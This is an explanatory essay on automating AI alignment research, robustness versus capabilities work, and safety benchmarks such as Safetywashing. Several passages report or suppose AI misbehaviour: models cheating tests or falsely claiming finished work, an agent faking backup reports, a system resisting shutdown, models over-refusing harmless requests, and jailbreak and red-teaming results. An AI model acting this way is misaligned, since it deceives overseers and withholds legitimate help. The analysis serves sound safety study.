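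That shopkeeper ran on an older model, but recent models are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's research and where they fell short. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of training-run monitoring tasks, but only 25% of tasks that required writing the code that serves models to users.

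The agents improved quickly. In March, working without human help, they completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. Researchers may have given the agents different work as they improved, which would make the comparison less exact. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considered humans central to AI development.

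These figures don't divide neatly into tasks that people can check and tasks that they can't. Engineers can test serving code quite well by running it and measuring whether it returns the right output quickly enough. The low success rate shows that agents can still be bad at a task with a good test. But the test makes engineers more likely to notice the failure, and the developer can train the next model on the result.

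By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Some of the proofs also had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Persuasive writing doesn't help a wrong proof pass this check. If a model produces 1,000 wrong proofs and one right one, the checker rejects the 1,000, and the wrong ones waste only computing time.

However, a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. A developer might correctly prove that the database agent never deletes the record of a customer flagged "active". The agent could still delete the records of seasonal customers, whom the company flags "inactive" over the winter. Somebody still has to judge whether the statement captures what the company cares about.

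These results are therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI systems' judgement is improving, and it may be improving just as fast. In 2025, Carlsmith already thought leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But nobody can produce a figure like OpenAI's 46% for questions on which experts disagree about the right answer. If AI systems' judgement is lagging, people may find out only after they have relied on it.

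### Safety research that looks right and is wrong

AI safety research requires a lot of this kind of judgement, and many people hope AI will do much of the work. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), recommends aiming first for AI systems that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People and these systems could then work out how to make much more powerful systems safe. The plan works only if each generation of AI becomes competent at safety research before the next generation becomes dangerous.

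Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) discusses John Wentworth's scenario in which this plan fails without any AI system plotting against people. A company asks an early but very useful AI system to work out how to align superintelligence. The system produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't safely test the solution by building a superintelligence, so it accepts the work, lets its systems keep improving themselves, and discovers the error too late, if at all.

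Demski based part of this worry on experience. When asked for a new proof, models often gave one that looked plausible but assumed what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first whose proofs fooled Demski for a while, and the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1 took longer to find. Those models are now old, and mathematical work from 2026 shows that AI systems can do far better. Demski also suggested testing a proof by asking the model for a version that a machine could check, and counting it as a failure if the model couldn't supply one.

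Much safety research has no such version. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a clear measurement has improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In "normal science", they run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics.
- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue about it.

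AI companies can do a lot of capability research by the first method. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, including experiments on whether models fake good behaviour, and is fairly optimistic about automating it. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as finding new ways an AI system could become dangerous, or judging whether a large body of evidence shows that a system is safe. People have a much weaker record of settling questions like these.

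A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capability research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people worked on automating alignment. The reader's reason was that people can ultimately judge capability research by fairly objective results, such as revenue from AI, and can try again if it fails. To evaluate alignment, they have to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty, and they may not get another try. If the reader is right, the competence that makes AI powerful would tend to arrive before the competence that makes it safe.

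Another reader objected to Demski that an AI system that produces slop just doesn't work very well, and asked why its ideas for improving itself wouldn't be as bad as its ideas about safety. Demski replied that people can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works in the short term, and discard the ones that don't. Long-term effects are harder to test, so the ideas that survive include some that cause trouble years later. This reply is convincing as long as short-term tests are enough to produce more powerful systems. If progress comes to depend on judgement that those tests don't reward, slop will slow capability research too.

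### Ten reassuring papers

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute give the most detailed account of how such errors could build up (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for it. The researchers are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

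If people train an AI system on their own approval in such cases, the system learns to make the mistakes they don't notice. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Human scientists make errors of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light. Later experiments and theories corrected them, but there might not be time to correct a similar mistake about the safety of a superintelligence.

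Some of the evidence from Bowkis and colleagues concerns dishonesty more than incompetence. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models. The cause may be that training rewarded work that looked finished, just as some tests reward guessing. Bowkis and colleagues exclude only AIs that strategically pursue a hidden objective, so their argument covers both honest mistakes and smaller faults of motivation.

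Their most original point is that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is an even chance that its next model is scheming. An AI researcher then writes ten papers, each based on a different test. A harmless model would pass every test, and a scheming one would pass each with a probability of one half. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to

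(1/2)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, a scheming model would pass all ten anyway. The probability that a scheming model passes everything is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the chance that this model is scheming is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

That is about 90 times as high. Even if each paper stated its own result correctly and mentioned the assumption, a company that multiplied the results together would still be far too confident. More papers would help only if some of them didn't rely on the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more hidden connections of this kind, because many copies of one model may write it.

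### Better models as checkers

One reply is that better models will also be better at finding errors. Carlsmith describes several ways for people to use models for this, such as having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, or splitting a hard evaluation into smaller parts. Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers they know. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them.

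Carlsmith's main hope is that AI systems will first automate experimental alignment research, whose results people can judge fairly well, and then run huge numbers of such studies. This could produce better ways to check conceptual research before anybody has to rely on it. Companies also have a commercial incentive to find better ways to check AI's work, since a company that wants AI to design products or find cures for cancer needs to know when the AI's ideas are bad. To that extent, the incentives premise supports the timing premise.

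But Carlsmith warns that companies may automate AI research first and leave biology for later. They might then solve the problem of evaluation only when their systems were already very powerful. Some questions may also be too hard for these methods. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, no matter how they divided the work or how many AI debates they heard.

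Bowkis and colleagues add that splitting up a safety assessment leaves smaller questions that still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model says about another. Someone then has to combine the answers, which brings back the problem of the ten papers. They accept that splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open whether this is true of alignment research.

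Whether better models make AI-written safety research more trustworthy depends on how often the research is wrong and how often reviewers miss the errors. Suppose 20% of one model's papers contain a serious error and reviewers miss 10% of these, so 2 papers in 100 are wrong and get through. Only 10% of the next model's papers contain a serious error, but the errors are subtler and reviewers miss 30% of them, so 3 in 100 get through. The premise that better models make fewer errors holds here, yet the research has become less trustworthy. If AI help brought the share of errors that reviewers miss back down to 10%, only 1 in 100 would get through.

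Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for safety research. One experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose would help to find out. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to catch them with AI help. Researchers could repeat this with each new generation of models to see whether checking was keeping pace. The results would be more reliable for errors that somebody had thought of hiding than for mistakes that everyone involved shared.

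## Whether robustness research is alignment work or capabilities work

Hiding errors in safety papers to see whether reviewers catch them would not change what any AI system is trying to do, but it could tell people when to distrust AI-written research. Someone who wants to fund alignment and avoid funding capabilities would have to decide whether that experiment counts. Most research on robustness raises the same difficulty, and the answer depends on which of three tests people apply:

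- Under the aims test, research is alignment work if it changes what a system is trying to do, and capabilities work if it changes what a system is able to do.
- Under the differential progress test, research is safety work if it advances safety more than it advances general capability.
- Under the neglect test, safety researchers should leave the work alone if other people would do it anyway.

The aims test follows from Christiano's definition of alignment. The neglect test is closer to the comparative claim, which is about how much good an extra safety researcher would do. People who disagree about robustness are often just applying different tests.

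### Two lists that count robustness as safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems behind accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from AI systems. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. It can't ask people about every object it might throw away, and it might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The last problem is distribution shift, where habits that were safe in the office might become dangerous if the robot moves to a factory.

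Amodei and colleagues sorted these problems by what went wrong. In the vase and switched-off vision examples, the designer gave the robot the wrong objective. In the factory example, the objective is right, and the robot would behave well if its beliefs were accurate. The factory problem is therefore very close to a competence failure, and isn't an alignment problem under the aims test. Amodei and colleagues still counted it as a safety problem because it causes accidents. Christiano, one of the six researchers, proposed his narrower definition of alignment two years later.

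*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also counted robustness as safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Hendrycks and Mazeika, divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers wider problems such as malicious uses of AI. Robustness helps a system withstand hazards such as attackers and unusual situations, while alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare reducing risk to running a chemical plant, which could sensibly use both protective clothing to make workers less vulnerable and safer chemicals to reduce the hazard.

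The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems and argues that a method for addressing one can often help with the other.

Under all these accounts, robustness research is safety research but not alignment research. It is "capabilities work" by definition only if that term covers everything other than alignment.

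### Critch's case that companies will do it anyway

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields on how much they would help to prevent AI risks as serious as human extinction, and on how neglected they were. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. These are five of the ten, with every score out of 10:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
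|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness gets a low score for neglect because technology companies can't sell products that fail whenever conditions change, and Critch expected "myopic commercial incentives" to keep advancing the work. It also scores low for helpfulness, because Critch thought companies would mostly use the results to release AI sooner and because researchers in the field rarely think about how their work will affect society.

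Christiano questioned the first of these reasons for the helpfulness score. Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a system as soon as it reaches some fixed level of reliability. Under that assumption, robustness research brings the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

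Suppose the database agent scores 5 points for reliability and 5 for speed, and gains a point on each every year. Robustness research then immediately adds 2 points for reliability. If the company releases the agent when reliability reaches 7, the research moves the release from two years away to today, and the agent is no more reliable than it would have been without the research. But if the company follows Christiano's rule and waits for a total of 14, the release moves from two years away to one, and the agent has 8 points for reliability instead of 7 and 6 for speed instead of 7.

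Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Events since then fit Christiano's rule better. Companies gave agents access to production databases before the agents could reliably tell live data from test data, and the leading models of autumn 2026 guessed at between 4% and 59% of the factual questions they couldn't answer correctly, depending on the model. Developers who were all waiting for the same level of reliability would probably not have released such different products. Even so, the research in this example did bring the release forward, which is a drawback if society needs the time to prepare.

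Critch's scores don't support the comparative claim either. Critch gives preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, the same helpfulness score as robustness, 1 out of 10, and a lower score for neglect. Critch thought alignment research in general was unhelpful for much the same reason, since it too would hasten the release of powerful systems. Someone who cites the helpfulness score for robustness as a reason to work on motivation would have to explain why they reject the same score for preference learning.

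The low score for neglect also covers a very broad field. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several signs that people are likely to neglect a problem, such as that it matters only in rare disasters or mostly harms people outside the transaction. Companies could therefore work hard on changes of date format for decades and still not fix a fault that destroys one hospital's records every few years.

### Improving safety without improving everything else

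Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a version of the differential progress test. They want researchers to measure how much a new method improves some aspect of safety and how much it improves general capability. They call any gain in general capability a "capabilities externality". The ideal method improves safety while leaving general capability roughly unchanged.

Suppose the database agent ignores 80% of the malicious instructions that strangers type into its delivery notes, and completes 80% of ordinary requests. One method raises the share of malicious instructions it ignores to 95% and changes nothing else. A second method does the same and also raises the success rate on ordinary requests to 90%. Most companies would prefer the second method, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather safety researchers worked on the first. A more capable agent may avoid more accidents, but it could also do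 more damage if somebody misused it or if its aims were bad, so the second method's overall effect on safety is harder to predict.

They argue that plenty of other people are already improving capability, so safety researchers can wait for those improvements and use them later. They don't regard capability as bad in itself. They also want safety features to reduce performance less, because developers are more likely to adopt a feature that doesn't make the product worse. A defence that blocked every malicious instruction and halved the agent's ordinary success rate would have no capabilities externality, but few companies would use it.

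Developers often train language models on what users prefer. This is alignment work under the aims test, because it is one way to get a model to try to do what people want. But users prefer answers from smarter models, so this training can also make a model more capable, and it may do no better than an ordinary capability improvement under the differential progress test.

### How *Safetywashing* measured the overlap

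In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured which safety benchmarks more capable models did better on. They used measurements because they thought arguments about whether resistance to attack is part of intelligence were an unreliable guide. Someone can argue that it is separate, because a person who resists poison better isn't any cleverer, or that it is part of intelligence, because a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks. The paper's title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

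They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. For example, the tiny model Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85.

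Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one, and −100% means the opposite. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, two of the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

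The results for robustness to difficult or hostile inputs varied enormously:

| Benchmark | What the system has to deal with | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, changed words and similar alterations | 65.5% |
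| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by text that a program has optimised | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people wrote to get past refusals | −31.4% |
| PGD | Photographs with tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that a language model has repeatedly reworded | −42.8% |

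This comes close to directly testing the errors premise for each kind of robustness separately. The results support the premise for hard photographs and awkwardly worded questions. Simply training a larger model would probably improve scores on those benchmarks, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else. The results count against the premise for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and for tiny calculated changes to photographs.

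The results for calibration depended on how Ren and colleagues measured it. They found a correlation of only 20.1% between language models' accuracy and a score based purely on the gap between confidence and accuracy. With another common measure, the Brier score, the correlation was 95.5%. The Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores are 0.24 and 0.09. A company could therefore replace the first model with the second and report better "calibration" when only accuracy had improved.

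Some alignment benchmarks mostly measured capability. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations by how well they match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. A researcher who used these correlations to avoid capabilities work would therefore study jailbreak resistance rather than how to match human preferences, although many people would call only the latter alignment.

### How far to trust the correlations

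The negative figures for jailbreaks are less certain than the table suggests. With only 26 models, a correlation of −31% is compatible with values from about −63% to +8%, and models from the same developer aren't fully independent. Weak models may also look safe because they can't complete a harmful request. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that one popular agent benchmark gives credit for safety when an agent tries to do something harmful and fails.

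The same audit shows how small samples can mislead. Across seven models, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −64%, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was 2%. The audit also found a correlation between models' knowledge and their resistance to jailbreaks of 8% among 21 models and 34% when the group was expanded to 41. The difference could be chance, and the tests weren't the same as in *Safetywashing*. Both figures are still below 40%, which supports the finding that capability and resistance to jailbreaks are only loosely related, but not the idea that capability makes models easier to jailbreak.

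*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), which tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, helps explain why the relationship is weak. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker, but more capable models were also better attackers. Capability therefore helps a great deal against an attacker whose methods don't improve, but much less against one who can also use the newest model. This may partly explain why results on old collections of attacks follow capability so closely. It can't be the full explanation, because the jailbreaks that Ren and colleagues used were also written in advance and for other models.

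Extra reasoning has helped in some tests and not others. When OpenAI had 40 people attack its o1-preview model, the model was clearly weakest at the lowest of five levels of reasoning, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). But in the large public competition of 2025 described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust and did almost nothing for o3-mini. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents can be easier to attack, or more likely to misbehave without any attacker. All these models are old now, so the results are better evidence that capability alone doesn't guarantee robustness than of how today's models would do.

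There is also some evidence that direct work on safety makes models safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than would be expected from greater general capability. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, models with similar knowledge often differed in safety depending on which company had made them. This fits the idea that developers' choices affect safety, though the audit couldn't show what caused the differences.

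A harder problem for the differential progress test is that "safety" isn't one measurable thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data to compare the benchmarks that had seemed distinct from capability. Many were almost uncorrelated with one another, although the three jailbreak benchmarks agreed closely. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently.

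Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. If a new defence makes the database agent ignore more malicious delivery notes, the agent may have learned to recognise attacks, or it may now also ignore harmless notes like "leave the parcel with a neighbour". A researcher who reported only the results on malicious notes would show differential progress in either case. The test is still useful, but it needs more than one measure of safety and a check on ordinary usefulness.

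### When robust abilities make a system more dangerous

*2-D Robustness* gives the strongest reason not to call robustness research alignment. Vladimir Mikulik describes two ways a system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may stop working, or it may remain competent but pursue a goal its developers never wanted. A sufficiently capable system that fails in the second way might even resist attempts to shut it down. Mikulik concludes that people might prefer some systems to get totally confused in new situations.

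Suppose the database agent has learned to make the nightly backup look complete, whether or not it is. The company then moves to a new database. If the agent can't operate it, the log fills with error messages and an engineer investigates. If the agent's abilities carry over, it writes a convincing report every night, and nobody finds out that a backup is incomplete until the company needs it. Research that helped the agent operate new databases would have made this company worse off.

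How often this matters depends on how likely aims are to survive, and on how much worse a competent failure is than a breakdown. Suppose a breakdown does 1 unit of harm and competent pursuit of the wrong aim does 100. Let *c* be the chance that the system's abilities survive in new conditions, and *a* the chance that its aims survive when its abilities do. Then

expected harm = (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (1 − *a*) × 100

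If aims survive 90% of the time, raising *c*, the chance that abilities survive, from 50% to 90% increases the expected harm from 5.5 units to 9.1. If aims survive 99.9% of the time, the same increase in *c* reduces the expected harm from 0.55 units to 0.19. With these numbers, more robust abilities reduce expected harm only if the chance of aims failing is below 1%.

Anyone who accepts the severity premise, that mistakes are much less harmful than bad motives, should take this argument seriously. The larger that difference is, the surer they need to be of a system's aims before making its abilities more robust. But this doesn't show that leaving abilities fragile would keep people safe. Companies will make agents cope with new databases anyway, because customers want them to. If *c* will rise whatever safety researchers do, the calculation is mainly a reason for them to raise *a* first.

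Work to raise *a* is itself a kind of robustness research. In the discussion with Critch, Christiano described the central task of research on distribution shift as making sure that a system keeps some property after deployment when people can test for it only during training. That property could be skill with databases or honesty about backups. Mikulik's argument is a reason to be careful about research that makes skills robust, but it does not weaken the case for making honesty robust.

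### Reward models and AI overseers

Mikulik's argument also doesn't apply in the same way to the tools developers use to shape a system's aims, such as reward models and AI overseers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that many alignment proposals rely on these tools, although safety researchers have often assumed that somebody would solve the tools' vulnerability to attack as a matter of course. The Go results are a reason to doubt that assumption, because KataGo still had a simple weakness long after it had surpassed every human player.

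The aims test can classify the same fix in two ways, depending on whose aims we mean. Consider a reward model that gives high marks to a database agent's false backup reports. Fixing the reward model changes what it can recognise, so this seems to be capabilities work. But the agent will now learn to make real backups instead of convincing reports, so the fix is alignment work if we apply the test to the agent.

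An overseer with robust abilities could still be dangerous if its aims were bad. It might be very hard to fool but choose to let harmful actions through. This is less of a worry for a reward model that only produces scores than for an overseer that plans and acts. Still, making overseers robust doesn't remove the need to understand what they are trying to do.

### Five projects under the three tests

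These five projects would all make AI systems more robust or help people find out whether they are. The answers are judgements, and the details of a project could change them.

| Project | Does it change aims or abilities? | Does it advance safety more than general capability? | Would it happen anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | Abilities | No | Yes |
| Training models to abstain when unsure | Either, depending on why they guess | Probably | Partly |
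| Adversarial training of a reward model | The reward model's abilities and the trained model's aims | Probably, if it targets errors that fool people | Partly |
| Mathematical guarantees on worst-case behaviour | Abilities | Yes | Mostly not |
| Tests for rare failures | Neither directly | Yes, unless developers mainly use them to improve performance | Not for the rarest failures |

The tests give the same result only for the larger training run, which they all classify as capabilities work. The run would probably still make the database agent better at handling unusual date formats and badly worded requests. Safety researchers can welcome that improvement without spending their own time on it.

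Training a model to abstain is harder to classify under the aims test, because a model may guess either because it is poorly calibrated or because it has learned to guess for a higher score. The training corrects a skill in the first case and an aim in the second. Abstention training does better under the differential progress test, since teaching a model to say "I don't know" gives it no new knowledge and may lower its score on ordinary tests. Some developers already do this work for their customers, but guessing rates vary widely, which suggests that others need more encouragement. The training also partly answers Mikulik's worry, because an agent that stops when it recognizes unfamiliar conditions is less likely to pursue the wrong aim in them.

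In adversarial training of a reward model, researchers search for answers that the reward model scores too highly, correct the scores and train it again. The other two tests give different results for different errors. If the reward model gives high scores to gibberish, the product will be visibly bad, so the developer will fix the problem anyway and get a more useful model. If it gives high scores to reports that also fool users, fixing it may improve safety a lot but do little for sales. A safety researcher should probably look for the second kind of error.

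Mathematical guarantees show most clearly how the aims test can mislead. Suppose engineers prove that the software around the database agent will never delete data unless a separate copy exists. The proof doesn't change what the agent wants, so by the aims test it isn't alignment work. But the guarantee would hold whether the agent was mistaken, under attack or trying to destroy the data. Companies have less reason to pay for guarantees on a neural network itself, because these have tended to make systems less accurate on ordinary inputs, as they did with image classifiers. A guarantee also covers only the condition that somebody wrote down, and here the separate copy might be out of date.

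Tests for rare failures don't improve a system's aims or abilities until somebody acts on the results. They can find both mistakes and bad motives, so it makes little sense to classify them as only alignment work or only capabilities work. Current benchmarks need a lot of improvement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% reduced safety to a pass or fail and ignored how severe a failure was, so a misspelt name and a destroyed database would count as the same result.

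Despite the low score for robustness, Critch thought the field was worth studying because of a similar problem. If people hand a million tasks to AI systems and want even a 55% chance that none leads to disaster, each task has to be about 99.99994% safe. A thousand safe trials are far too few to establish that, especially if conditions keep changing. But Critch's worry about faster releases also applies to these tests. A company whose agent passed might connect it to a more important database sooner, so the tests would make people safer only if they caught the failures that mattered and the company waited when its agent failed.
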